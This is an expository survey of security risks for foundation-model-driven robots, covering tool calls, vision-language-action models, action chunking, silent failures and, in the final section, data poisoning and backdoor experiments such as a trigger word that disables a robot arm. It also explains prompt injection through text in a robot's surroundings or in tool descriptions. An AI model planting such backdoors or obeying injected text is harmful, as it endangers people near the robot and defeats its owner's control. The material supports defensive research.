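# Security of AI systems that act in the physical world, from data collection to physical action

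## Foundation models, robots and the vocabulary of security

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The most familiar kind is the large language model, which takes in and produces text. Since the early 2020s, engineers have connected foundation models to software tools and robots, so a model's output can now delete a file or close a gripper. An output that a machine executes to change a digital or physical system is called an action. Robots that work this way are examples of physical AI, which *Physical AI* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) defines as artificial systems that perceive, model and act on the physical world through continuous feedback. Researchers who study the security of these systems ask how someone could deliberately make them misbehave, at any point from recording the training data to moving the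 machine, and how to prevent it.

### Language models, vision-language models and VLAs

Suppose someone asks a robot to put a red brick in a tray. A language model can turn the request into a list of steps, but it cannot locate the brick because it has no image of the table. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images as well as text, so it can find the brick in a photograph and answer in words. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot actions, for instance a target position for each joint. Developers usually make a VLA by fine-tuning a VLM, or training it further, on recordings of robots at work. Google DeepMind established this approach in July 2023 with RT-2.

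The type of model determines how much of the robot it controls. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 96 papers on the security and privacy of such robots, describes language models and VLMs as planners, which turn a goal into an ordered list of steps. Another component then works out the movements. A VLA does both, and may never produce a plan that a person could read.

### Three generations of robots

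Gong and colleagues sort robots into three generations. First-generation robots repeat trajectories that an engineer programmed in advance, in surroundings arranged to suit them. They are precise but cannot adapt if someone moves a part. For the second generation, engineers describe the robot and its environment in equations, which software uses to plan the robot's movements. One program builds a map while tracking the robot's place in it, another searches for a collision-free path, and a controller works out the motor commands. These robots can steer round a chair but cannot understand a phrase such as "the chair by the window". Third-generation robots use foundation models to provide that understanding.

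Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, divide the generations differently. Their first runs from the 1950s to the 1970s, their second covers robots with sensors and if-then rules up to the 2000s, and their third covers every robot since the 2010s that uses AI to plan and learn. The third generation includes many more robots than those with foundation models, so the division by Gong and colleagues is more useful for security. Gong and colleagues' generations can still overlap within one system. In VoxPoser, from 2023, OpenAI's GPT models mark out where the arm should go, and optimisation software from their second generation moves it.

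*LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift in robotics from explicit models, which engineers formulate by hand, to implicit models, which a computer learns from data. Learned control is attractive because it tends to improve as the data grow, while hand-built pipelines are laborious to extend and accumulate errors from one module to the next. It also allows whoever supplies the data to influence how the robot moves.

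Foundation models also change the inputs a robot receives. An older robot receives structured goals, sensor readings and calls through a fixed interface. A robot with a foundation model may also take in free-form speech, the words on a sign, retrieved web pages, a memory of earlier sessions and messages from other robots. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, argue that such content can direct the robot's physical actions once it enters the control loop, and that an attacker who can manipulate what the model trusts may therefore not need to break into a motor controller. Older weaknesses, such as false sensor signals and insecure communication channels, remain.

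The number of these robots in use is hard to estimate because the headline industry statistics sort robots by shape and purpose, not by software. The nearest available figure is for full-size humanoids (taller than 140 cm). Makers sold about 7,000 of them for commercial and professional use in 2025, according to *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026), a reprint of a press release from the International Federation of Robotics. As a proxy, this figure could be too high or too low. Some of the 7,000 may depend very little on a foundation model, since the federation notes that most humanoid applications are still specialised and often need a human operator. The count also leaves out robot arms, including those that Nomagic says it runs with a VLA in live warehouses, as reported in *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots* (Constantin, 2026).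 For comparison, factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in the same year, according to the federation's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*.

### A tabletop arm

Most of what follows can be illustrated with a tabletop arm that has two cameras and runs a downloaded VLA, fine-tuned by its owner on demonstrations shared by strangers. Hobbyists and laboratories build such systems, often with the SO-101, which NVIDIA's course page *LeRobot* describes as an arm with six degrees of freedom for research and education. The arms usually come in pairs. A person moves the "leader" arm by hand, the "follower" copies the motion, and a computer records the result as a demonstration. Cadene and colleagues put the cost of an arm at about €225.

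The example model is SmolVLA, which the company Hugging Face published for anyone to download. It has 450 million parameters and needs under two gigabytes of memory on a consumer graphics card. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026) describes a set-up of this kind, in which a robot arm picks up a Lego brick and places it on a target zone. The model receives two colour images, a written instruction and six numbers that give the current state of the joints. It returns an action chunk, which is a short sequence of future actions, each consisting of six joint positions. The controller, which is conventional software, turns these positions into motor commands.

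The demonstrations come from a large, loosely connected community. By September 2025, more than 2,200 people had shared over 16,000 datasets in the format of LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source robotics library. More than half of those datasets came from the SO-101 or its predecessor, the SO-100. By Cadene and colleagues' counts, datasets for these two cheap arms average about 15 demonstrations each, compared with nearly 1,600 for the Franka Panda, a far more expensive arm common in research laboratories. Professional developers also use community datasets. The training data for *MolmoAct2* (2026), a robot model meant for real-world use, include 1,222 public datasets from 377 users of the SO-100 and SO-101, containing 38,059 demonstrations and roughly 184 hours of recording.

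An arm this cheap is unlikely to hurt anyone badly, but the same type of model also controls much heavier robots. Figure AI controls its humanoids with a VLA called Helix. According to Yang and colleagues, a former safety engineer at the company has alleged in a lawsuit that its robots can strike with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull.

### The life cycle

The arm passes through six phases, and each leaves something behind that the next one relies on.

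- Data collection produces a dataset: video from the cameras, the joint positions at each moment and a line of text that names the task.
- Training produces a model file, the millions of numbers (weights) that fix how inputs become actions. For the arm this happens twice, once at the publisher and once on the owner's computer.
- Testing produces evidence, typically success rates for the assembled system, on which somebody bases a decision to use it.
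- Deployment produces the actions themselves, along with logs and images of wherever the robot works.
- Maintenance produces new versions of the model and the software around it, often with the help of data from deployment.
- Retirement should leave no usable remains, which means that the owner erases the stored data and the weights before the hardware goes to recycling or to a buyer.

Other writers divide the cycle differently. Gong and colleagues begin with a specification stage, in which designers settle requirements and architecture, and they group data collection and training together as "development". For the arm, it is better to keep those two separate, because the people who record the demonstrations have usually never met the person who trains on them, and neither group can see what the other did. Yang and colleagues add that an error in an early stage can alter the inputs and decisions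 of every later one. A fault may therefore go unnoticed until several phases after it entered, which is the first reason to secure every phase.

### Security, safety and privacy

Liu and colleagues distinguish security from safety, using the example of a robot that overlooks an obstacle. Security is protection against an intentional adversary. Safety also covers harm from honest error, such as a mistaken perception, a bad plan or an unstable controller. For example, a robot arm may break a coffee mug because its model failed to detect the mug. If glare from a window washed out the image, this is a failure of safety alone. If somebody stuck a printed pattern on the mug to make the model miss it, this is what they call a "security-induced safety failure".

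The best-known accidents so far involved no attacker. Yang and colleagues cite one in which a self-driving taxi dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street because the perception software misclassified the situation and the planner began to pull over when it should have kept the car still. An attacker would want to cause the same sequence, in which a wrong perception leads to a reasonable-looking plan and then to an injury.

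Researchers do not agree on how to use the terms "security" and "safety". Gong and colleagues treat physical harm as a consequence of security and privacy risks rather than as the subject of a separate safety field, and their definition of security includes failures without an adversary. The narrower definition, which requires an adversary, is easier to work with because the two kinds of failure need different remedies. An engineer who adds glare to the training images can expect a lasting reduction in errors caused by glare, whereas an adversary will look for a way around a new defence.

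Specialists divide security further by the adversary's goal. An attack on integrity changes data or behaviour, as the printed pattern does. An attack on availability stops the machine from working when its owner needs it, for example by freezing an arm in mid-task. Confidentiality concerns secrets, so it overlaps with privacy. Gong and colleagues define privacy as the protection of sensitive information from excessive collection, inference, retention, exposure or misuse. A robot can fail to protect privacy while performing every movement correctly. Gong and colleagues cite TidyBot, a household robot that works out from a few examples where its owner likes things put away. They also cite research by Christie and colleagues, which found that anyone who can run a personalised robot model can infer its user's preferences from the robot's behaviour.

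### Attack surfaces, trust boundaries and access

A trust boundary is a point where information passes into a part of the system with more authority. For example, a robot arm should take its task from the instructions its owner types, not from a note lying on the table. Both reach the model as words, however, and if the arm carries out what the note says, the system has treated text from its surroundings as a command.

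An attack surface is a point at which an attacker can first influence the system. Almost every attack on a robot ends in a wrong movement, so classifying attacks by their final effect would barely distinguish them. Liu and colleagues therefore describe an attack by four items, ⟨B₀, M, P, E⟩: the first boundary that the attacker compromises, the mechanism, the path through later parts of the system, and the final effect. With the note on the table, B₀ is the physical scene. The camera works and the model reads the words correctly, but the rule about whose instructions to follow fails. With the pattern on the mug, B₀ is the camera image, which no longer gives the model a usable view of the object. Better vision would help against the pattern but not against the note. Liu and colleagues distinguish twelve such surfaces, from training data to the commands that drive the motors. Gong and colleagues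 use only four broad layers, but they also classify each risk by where it enters the system.

Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. With black-box access, an attacker can only supply inputs and observe outputs, as any user can. Grey-box access adds partial knowledge, such as the model's architecture or some of its internal signals. White-box access covers all of the model's internals, including its weights, and sometimes the training process. An attack that required white-box access in an experiment is weak evidence of what a passer-by could do. The level of access also depends on how the owner obtained the model. Anyone can download SmolVLA, so every attacker has white-box access to the model the arm's owner started with, but not to the version the owner fine-tuned at home.

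Besides access to the model, Liu and colleagues consider a system-level adversary, who can reach the network, the login credentials or the messages between a robot's components, and they treat physical proximity as a further dimension. The survey by Gong and colleagues illustrates why proximity should be listed separately. Of the 25 security risks they tabulate for the model itself, 11 assume white-box access, 10 assume black-box access, and four are labelled "none". In two of those four, the attacker places misleading text in the robot's surroundings. This attacker doesn't need to see inside the model, but somebody has to put the text in front of the camera. A visitor with a pen could do that to the arm on the table, while a specialist abroad who has studied every weight in the model may have no way to get an object into the room.

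## How a model's output becomes an action

A foundation model takes in numbers that represent words, images or joint positions and outputs numbers that represent words or movements. Other software must execute this output before a file is deleted or a Lego brick moves. The developers of that software decide how much the model can affect, and therefore how much an attacker can gain by influencing it.

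### Tool calls

Suppose the owner of the tabletop arm asks an AI assistant to delete the failed demonstrations from a folder of recordings. The assistant's developer has already written functions that list, read and delete files, which engineers call tools. Anthropic's *How tool use works* sets out the steps for the company's Claude models:

1. The application sends the model the owner's request, together with the name of each tool, its purpose and the arguments it takes.
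2. The model writes a structured request, for instance the name of the listing tool and the folder to list. The request is in JSON, a text format that ordinary software can parse.
3. The application extracts the arguments and runs the function.
4. The application adds the result, here a list of files, to the conversation and sends everything back to the model.
5. The model requests another tool, such as the one that deletes a file, or writes its final answer. The application repeats the cycle until the model stops requesting tools.

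The model does not run tools itself, and it receives a description of each tool rather than the code. If a developer describes a function as archiving files when it actually erases them, the model cannot detect this before calling it. Anthropic's servers run some tools, such as web search, and several searches may finish before the application receives anything. A developer can therefore inspect each request in advance only for tools that the application runs.

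Developers used to write a separate connector for each pair of application and service. In November 2024 Anthropic introduced a common format, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), with which ten applications and a hundred services need 110 connectors instead of 1,000. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) count more than 10,000 public MCP servers by December 2025 in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*. They also point out, as a weakness, that tool descriptions are often ordinary prose that goes straight into the model's context, the text from which the model computes its next output. A description written by a stranger can therefore steer the model.

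### Planners with a library of skills

Robots can use the same cycle, with skills such as "grasp" or "go to the shelf" in place of file operations. SayCan, an early example from 2022, combined two estimates. A language model estimated how likely a skill was to help, and a second model, trained on robot data, estimated how likely the skill was to succeed from the robot's current position.

A current example is Gemini Robotics ER 2 (ER stands for "embodied reasoning"), which Google DeepMind released on 30 July 2026. The model is a VLM, and its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), lists text as its only output. Hansen and Xu, in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), explain that the model plans the task and calls lower-level controllers to carry out each movement. The developer declares these controllers as tools, and they can include a VLA or a navigation program.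 In their demonstration with Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, the model has the robot fetch a snack by calling Spot's existing functions for walking and moving the arm.

A broad tool might send the robot to a named place and leave the route to conventional software. Google's *Task orchestration* uses a narrower one, a function called "move" in a mock interface, to put a blue block in an orange bowl. The narrower the function, the more the outcome depends on the numbers the model fills in.

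According to Google's *Robotics with streaming*, developers mark physical actions as "blocking" so that the model waits for the robot to finish before it chooses the next step. The robot's software then reports the result. In Google's sample program, a placeholder always reports success, and developers have to replace it with code for their own robot. If that code reports success while the gripper is empty, only the camera can reveal the mistake.

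The planner gets limited feedback from the camera. The interface accepts at most one video frame per second, and the model does not respond to a frame alone. Google's sample program therefore sends a short text after each frame, asking the model whether the current step is going well or is complete. Hansen and Xu tested this kind of judgement by having ER 2 assign video frames to one of five levels of progress. It chose the correct level 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. It was better at finding the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds.

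On long tasks, the planner has to notice failures and try again. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. If a robot made 300 independent decisions per task, each correct 99% of the time, and could not repair a mistake, it would finish about 5% of its tasks (0.99³⁰⁰).

### Models that write robot programs

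A model can also write a program that calls the robot's functions, as Code as Policies demonstrated in 2022. A program can contain loops, conditions and arithmetic, so one output can cover a request such as "move every red brick five centimetres to the left, unless the tray is full". A planner that calls one skill at a time would have to query the model again for each brick.

Programs are harder to limit than a list of skills. Each function may be harmless when an engineer tests it alone, but the model can combine or repeat functions in ways that nobody tested. The distinction between digital and physical systems also becomes less useful when one model can control both. Google's *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Preview* lists function calling, code execution and computer use among the model's capabilities, so a developer can give the same model control of a robot and a desktop computer.

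### VLAs and the encoding of movement

A VLA outputs the robot's movements directly. Google DeepMind released two such models in July 2026: Gemini Robotics 2, which can control a whole humanoid, including its legs and fingers, and the smaller Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, which runs on the robot's own computer. The smaller model's card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), describes its output as "Robot actions as numerical values".

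Mathematically, a VLA is a policy, π(a | o, l), which gives the probability of an action a given an observation o and an instruction l. The observation consists of camera images and usually the positions of the joints. If the brick is to the left of the gripper and the instruction is to pick it up, a good policy gives leftward movements a high probability. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, write the policy more fully as π_θ(a_t | o_≤t, l), where θ is the model's weights and o_≤t is all observations up to time t. The formula has no term for whether an action is safe or possible. Training usually adjusts θ to make the actions in recorded demonstrations more probable.

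Li and colleagues describe three components that modern VLAs share. A visual encoder turns images into lists of numbers, a language backbone combines these with the instruction, and an action decoder turns the result into commands. Developers have built the decoder in several ways.

Two older models, RT-2 and OpenVLA (an open model with seven billion parameters from 2024), used action tokens. A language model writes by choosing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a fixed vocabulary. RT-2 and OpenVLA produced movements in the same way, by dividing each range of movement into bins and assigning a token to each bin. If one command can move the gripper up to 5 cm left or right, 256 bins divide that 10 cm range into steps of about 0.39 mm, which is fine enough for most work on a table. This method is slow because the model generates the tokens one after another. One action for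 the tabletop arm's six joints would take six tokens, and fifty actions would take 300.

A continuous action head is a small network, attached to the backbone, that outputs all the numbers of an action together, without sorting them into bins. The simplest kind returns a single best estimate, which works badly when the demonstrations contain two good answers. If half the demonstrators reached round a mug on the left and half on the right, the average of their movements runs into the mug.

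Flow matching, which developers adopted for vision-language-action models (VLAs) with π0 in 2024, can produce different valid movements for the same images and instruction. The software starts with random numbers in place of the action, and different starts can lead to different movements. The model uses the images, the instruction and the current numbers to compute how each number should change. The software makes a small part of that change, and the cycle repeats. With five steps, each step replaces the action a with a + 0.2 · v(a, τ, o, l), where v is the model's output, o is the images, l is the instruction, and τ rises from 0 to 1. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026), an open VLA, uses five steps and takes 80 milliseconds on a high-end consumer graphics card.

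### Action chunks and old images

A controller that runs at 50 Hz needs a new command every 20 milliseconds, but π0 takes 76 milliseconds to generate its output, according to *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026). *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) cites a best time of 321 milliseconds for OpenVLA, from researchers who had optimised the model for speed. Developers therefore have the model predict a chunk of actions from each observation.

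A chunk of fifty actions run at 50 Hz lasts one second. *SmolVLA* (2025) explains that robots typically execute the entire chunk before they pass a new observation to the model, so the arm would move for that second without one. A person can walk 1.2 metres in that time. The controller can still read the joint sensors and keep the arm on its path, but the model does not revise the path.

Developers can shorten this gap by running only part of each chunk, often about half. Running more of it makes the robot slower to react to new information, while running less tends to make its movement jerky, because successive chunks may take different routes round the same obstacle. Many systems also compute the next chunk while the robot executes the current one. With π0, this computation takes about as long as four actions, at 20 milliseconds each. If the robot runs 25 actions from each chunk, the image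 used to compute the last action is about 0.58 seconds old when that action ends.

Running the model on a remote computer adds further delay. *Learning High-Frequency Continuous Action Chunks in Latent Space* (2026) reports experiments in which the model runs on a remote server and each chunk contains 48 actions covering 0.8 seconds. The network adds about 87 milliseconds of delay on average, mostly because the robot has to send images. The robot discards any actions that are already out of date when a new chunk arrives. If the arm has to stop sooner than this delay allows, a component other than the VLA must stop it.

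### The closed loop

Liu and colleagues describe all these designs with one chain:

(u, m_t, o_t) → s_t → h_t → p_t → a_t → r_{t+1} → x_{t+1}

The subscript t marks the moment, and t+1 the moment after it. For the tabletop arm, the symbols could stand for the following:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| u | Task | "Put the red brick in the tray" |
| m | Memory and retrieved information | The owner keeps bricks in the left tray |
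| o | Observation | Two camera images and six joint readings |
| s | Estimated state of the world | The brick is 10 cm to the right of the tray |
| h | Internal reasoning | The gripper must approach from above |
| p | Plan | Reach, grasp, lift, place |
| a | Action | A chunk of joint positions |
| r | State of the robot | Where the joints are after the movement |
| x | State of the environment | Where the brick is after the movement |

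The cameras then record the new scene as o_{t+1}, and the cycle starts again. In a VLA, s, h and p may exist only as numbers inside the model, or may not exist separately at all.

A closed loop can correct errors. If the gripper stops a centimetre too far to the left, the next image shows the gap and the next action can close it. Without correction, small errors add up. If a gripper receives each command as a shift from its present position, and the model always chooses the bin immediately to the left of the correct one, every step adds 0.39 mm of error in the same direction. No single step looks unusual, but the gripper is about 2 cm off after a chunk of fifty steps and about 8 cm off after 200 uncorrected steps. If the same error fell to the left or right at random, the typical drift after 200 steps would be only about 5.5 mm (0.39 mm × √200).

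This arithmetic applies to commands that specify a shift. On the tabletop arm, SmolVLA outputs joint positions, so an error in one command does not automatically carry over to the next. The arm can still drift if the observations are wrong. Liu and colleagues describe how a visual error changes the start of a chunk, the resulting movement changes the scene and the camera's view, and the next observation causes another error. *PhysReflect-VLA* (2026) adds that most VLAs produce actions without checking whether the movement is physically possible or stable. Small errors can then grow into failures that the robot cannot undo, especially when it touches objects. For example, the arm cannot reach a brick it has knocked off the table, even if the next image is accurate.

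### Failures without an attacker

Robots with VLAs fail often even when nobody interferes. Google DeepMind tested On-Device 2 on the SO-101, the same type of arm as in the tabletop example, after training the model on varying amounts of data for each task. The success rate rose from 6.7% with the least data to 53.3% with the most. An owner used to such results would struggle to notice sabotage that made the arm fail slightly more often.

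Some of these failures come from the way the models generate actions. Soh and Lim (2026), in *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, define an action hallucination as an action that would violate physical laws or the constraints of the environment, for example by passing the gripper through a solid object. The hallucination rate is the probability that the model outputs such an action. A plan hallucination is a sequence of actions that contains an invalid action or fails to reach the goal.

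Soh and Lim prove that better training cannot remove every action hallucination from certain models. For example, an arm may be able to pass a mug on the left or the right. A flow-matching model turns a random start into a movement, and slightly different starts give slightly different movements. If some starts send the arm to the left and others send it to the right, some starts between them must send it into the mug.

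Suppose, as a simplified example, that the random start is a single number drawn from the standard bell curve, that 10 cm of forbidden space separates the two safe routes, and that changing the start by one unit shifts the movement by at most 50 cm. The starts that lead into the forbidden space then span at least 0.2 units. If the model chooses left and right equally often, this span lies in the middle of the bell curve, where an interval that wide contains about 8% of all draws, so at least about 8% of the movements would be invalid. Soh and Lim's general formula gives the same figure for this case.

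Developers can reduce the failure rate, but each method has a drawback. Letting the model drop one of the two routes makes it less adaptable. Letting the movement change more abruptly with the random start usually makes training less stable. Soh and Lim prefer to add a discrete choice between left and right before the continuous part begins, but the component that makes this choice can be wrong. The theorem shows only that the failure rate is above zero, and the rate may be very small in a model that switches abruptly. But the proof assumes that the model has perfect information about the scene, and real robots also make perception errors.

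*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) traces an error caused by an outdated map through a hypothetical warehouse robot. At 1.2 metres per second, the robot covers 0.30 metres during its 0.25-second reaction time and another 0.45 metres while braking at 1.6 metres per second squared. With a safety margin of 0.20 metres, it needs 0.95 metres of clear space. A pallet blocks part of its view, so it can confirm only 0.80 metres, but the map shows the aisle as free. The planner proposes a shortcut. A filter for harmful instructions passes the request because driving to a pallet is not a harmful instruction, and the controller accepts the speed because it relies on the same map. The paper, written by the founder of a company called STATE16, calls this a silent failure because every component keeps running and none reports a fault.

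The robotaxi accident in San Francisco followed this pattern. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, but hit her and stopped. Cruise later told the US road-safety regulator that the software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. The software therefore commanded the taxi to pull over out of traffic, and the taxi dragged her about six metres. A check for obstacles on the road ahead would not have prevented this injury, because she was underneath the taxi.

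The Cruise accident did not involve a foundation model. The company's software had separate components for perception and planning, which helped investigators trace the error to one wrong classification. An end-to-end vision-language-action (VLA) model may not produce such an intermediate result. Even for a missed grasp, *Physical AI* lists three possible causes: an outdated estimate of the object's position, an unsuitable grasp or late execution. Investigators would need evidence from each component to tell these causes apart, and the same evidence to tell an accident from an attack.

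### When text carries authority

A harmful answer from a chatbot usually does damage only if a person reads it and acts on it. When software executes the output, no person has to act. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model may open files, retrieve passwords, run code or carry out financial operations before a human reviewer can intervene. The word "delete" is harmless in an essay, but in the right field of a tool call it erases a file, because the program that parses the call treats the word as a command.

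It therefore matters who wrote the text that reaches the model. Like the note on the table, a downloaded file reaches the model as words alongside the owner's request, and Zhang and colleagues point out that nothing enforces a separation between instructions and data. They call the result a "confused deputy", the computer security term for a program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Prompt injection exploits this weakness by getting the model to treat text from an unauthorised source as an instruction.

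Liu and colleagues call the action interface a privilege boundary because it is where a model's output gains the power to move a machine. It features in 29 of the 58 attacks and 46 of the 61 defences they surveyed. These counts measure research attention, not how often attackers target the interface in practice. A filter that checks only the words is not enough, because the same output can contain an innocent explanation and a wrong coordinate, speed or grasp target.

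The three physical routes differ in what software can check before the robot moves. A planner's tool call names a skill, which a program can compare with a list of permitted skills and limits. Generated code is also readable, but its effect may depend on values unknown until it runs. A VLA outputs only numbers, which software can check against joint limits and the positions of known obstacles, but it cannot easily infer the purpose of the movement. The same six joint positions may place a brick in a tray or push a cup off the table, depending on what is there.

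On-Device 2's model card presents the lack of text output as an advantage, because a model that outputs only movements cannot write harmful content. It can still output harmful movements, and Google DeepMind recommends combining the VLA with an embodied-reasoning model, conventional low-level controllers and hardware safety mechanisms. An embodied-reasoning model is not a safety device either. The model card for ER 2, one such model, prohibits safety-critical uses, such as those in which a malfunction could foreseeably kill or injure someone.

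A developer can make an assistant safer by leaving the "delete" function off its list of tools, because the model can do only what the software allows. A vision-language-action (VLA) model has no such list; the controller limits its movements, and within those limits its behaviour depends largely on the demonstrations it learned from.

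## Data collection: who supplies the training data and how it can be tampered with

Developers of a vision-language-action (VLA) model combine data from several sources, and different people can alter each of them. Data poisoning means tampering with training data to change how the trained model behaves. The attacker doesn't need access to the finished robot.

### Where the data come from

Most VLAs start with data from the web. Developers first train the visual encoder and the language backbone on web text, video captions and images with descriptions, as Li and colleagues describe. Anyone who can edit a public page can tamper with this data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used training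 collection. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists filters based on web addresses, word lists and classifiers. These filters mainly remove toxic or sensitive content, so a poisoned page that reads like any other can get through.

The movements come from people who operate robots. An operator can alter every part of a demonstration: the scene, the movement and the name of the task. A company that employs its operators can supervise them and check what they upload. *AIRoA MoMa* (2026) describes such checks for data collected with a fleet of mobile robots. Software first checks for interrupted sensor streams and sessions in which the robot did not move. It then checks for missing success labels, unusual durations, repeated camera frames and odd joint positions, and people inspect a random sample.

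*From Foundation to Application* (2026) used such filters to cut about 90,000 hours of robot recordings to 50,000. One measure was jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, which is high when a movement is abrupt. Both projects were looking for faulty recordings, so their filters may miss a smooth movement that is deliberately wrong.

Outsiders sometimes write the instructions that are paired with a robot's movements. For *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation* (2021), workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk wrote two descriptions for each of 3,000 robot episodes. The researchers dropped episodes in which the workers saw no activity or could not tell what the robot was doing, which left 1,600. The workers could change the description of a movement but not the movement itself.

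Developers then pool datasets. Open X-Embodiment combines about one million demonstrations from 22 types of robot at 21 institutions. *FineVLA* (2026) converted ten open datasets, containing 972,247 trajectories in total, to a format based on LeRobot's, and people reviewed the annotations. Each institution can alter its own part of a pool, and whoever runs the conversion software can alter all of it.

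The volunteer datasets on LeRobot are the easiest source to add data to, because anyone can publish one. *SmolVLA* selected 481 of them by robot type, number of episodes, overall quality and frame coverage. None of these criteria concerns who made the recordings. Many task descriptions were useless ("Hold", "Up" or an unfilled placeholder), so *SmolVLA* used a VLM to write new ones from sample images and the original text.

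Simulators also supply demonstrations, and *Pure Vision Language Action (VLA) Models* (2025) treats them as the main alternative to real-world recording. The people who build the simulator, its virtual objects and any models that generate scenes or labels can alter the simulated data. These generative models can also pass on faults from their own training data.

Finally, robots in use send back logs, which developers use to train the next version. Anyone who gives the robot an instruction or arranges the objects in front of it therefore contributes to the training data. Developers who keep only successful episodes still depend on the person or system that judges success. Securing live telemetry is a separate problem that concerns the robot's network and cloud services.

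### Why a model copies its demonstrations

Most VLAs learn by behaviour cloning, or imitation of recorded demonstrations. Li and colleagues write the quantity that training minimises as:

L_BC(θ) = −E_{(τ,l)∼D} [ Σ_{t=1}^{T} log π_θ(a_t | o_≤t, l) ]

D is the dataset, τ is a demonstration with T time steps, l is its instruction, and E is the average over the dataset. As before, π_θ(a_t | o_≤t, l) is the probability the model gives the recorded action. A step adds about 0.1 to the sum if that probability is 0.9, and about 4.6 if it is 0.01. Training therefore makes the model more likely to do whatever the demonstrator did. Flow-matching models such as SmolVLA minimise a different quantity, but it also measures how far the model's output is from the recorded actions.

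The formula does not distinguish causes from coincidences. Suppose a volunteer always has the lamp on when putting the brick in the left-hand tray and off when putting it in the right-hand one. The model can lower its error by using the lamp to predict the tray. If an owner then works by daylight with the lamp off, the arm will tend to put the brick in the right-hand tray.

An attacker can create such a pairing on purpose. A backdoor is behaviour hidden in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger, such as a word or an object, is present. If p is the poisoned share of the data, training minimises

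(1 − p) · L_clean + p · L_poisoned

When the trigger occurs only in the poisoned demonstrations, the model can reduce both terms by imitating those demonstrations when the trigger is present and the clean ones when it is absent. Learning one behavior barely interferes with learning the other, so normal performance need not suffer, and a test without the trigger will probably miss the backdoor.

*Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (Kalra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of poisoned training data in a simulated driving game. The attacker could edit the dataset but had no control over training. With 2.31% of the dataset poisoned, the model chose to accelerate in about 96% of the images that contained the trigger, compared with 31% for an unpoisoned model. The average score in the game barely changed (839 against 841). The attacker altered only the images,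 not the recorded actions, so a reviewer who checked those actions would have found nothing wrong.

Gong and colleagues distinguish data poisoning from malicious fine-tuning, in which the attacker controls the training itself or the published model file. Malicious fine-tuning lets an attacker do more, but an owner can avoid it by training the model in-house. In-house training does not protect against poisoned data.

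### The smolVLA experiment

In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, from July 2026, Stefan Bühler and Mark Schutera tested data poisoning on an SO-101 with the Lego task described earlier. They trained three models on the same 320 clean episodes plus zero, one and three poisoned episodes respectively. Each model then made 120 attempts of up to 30 seconds on the real robot, 30 with an ordinary instruction and 90 with the trigger word somewhere in the instruction.

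| Poisoned episodes | Success with ordinary instruction | Success with trigger word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | about 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | about 50% | 0% |

With three poisoned episodes in the training data, the arm failed all 90 attempts that included the trigger word. It stopped the task and moved to a fixed posture, which makes this an attack on availability.

The trigger word reduced the success rate even for the model trained without poisoned episodes, to 27.8%. Comparing the 6.7% success rate after training with a single poisoned episode with the 50% for ordinary instructions therefore overstates the effect of the poisoning, which was a drop of about 21 percentage points, from 25 successes in 90 attempts to 6. The model trained with one poisoned episode also predicted movements close to those in the clean recordings, so it had not learned the fixed posture. Bühler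 and Schutera trained only one model on each dataset, and another training run might have given a different figure. In *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in a language model that calls tools, the random seed of the training run determined the outcome when the number of poisoned examples was near the minimum.

The finding that normal success did not change also has a wide margin of error. If a model succeeds in 15 of 30 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be between about 33% and 67%. The experiment rules out a collapse in normal performance but not a moderate loss, which an owner might well overlook.

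Bühler and Schutera tested one arm, one task, one trigger word and one goal, which was to disable the robot. Making a robot carry out a different task is harder. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, tested two older attacks in simulation with 1% of the demonstrations poisoned. When the trigger was present, the better of the two made robots fail their assigned task in about 78% of attempts, but complete the attacker's task in only 15.5%. Huang and colleagues' new attack raised the 15.5% figure to 78.2%, but it assumed that the attacker also ran the training.

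### A fixed share or a fixed count

SmolVLA's developers trained it on about 22,900 episodes that volunteers contributed in 481 datasets, which average 48 episodes each. Bühler and Schutera project that an attacker would need about 230 poisoned episodes in a collection of that size, enough to fill almost five average datasets. The projection scales up from three poisoned episodes in 323, or roughly 1%, and assumes that the number needed grows in proportion to the clean data. If the number stayed the same, three episodes would be enough.

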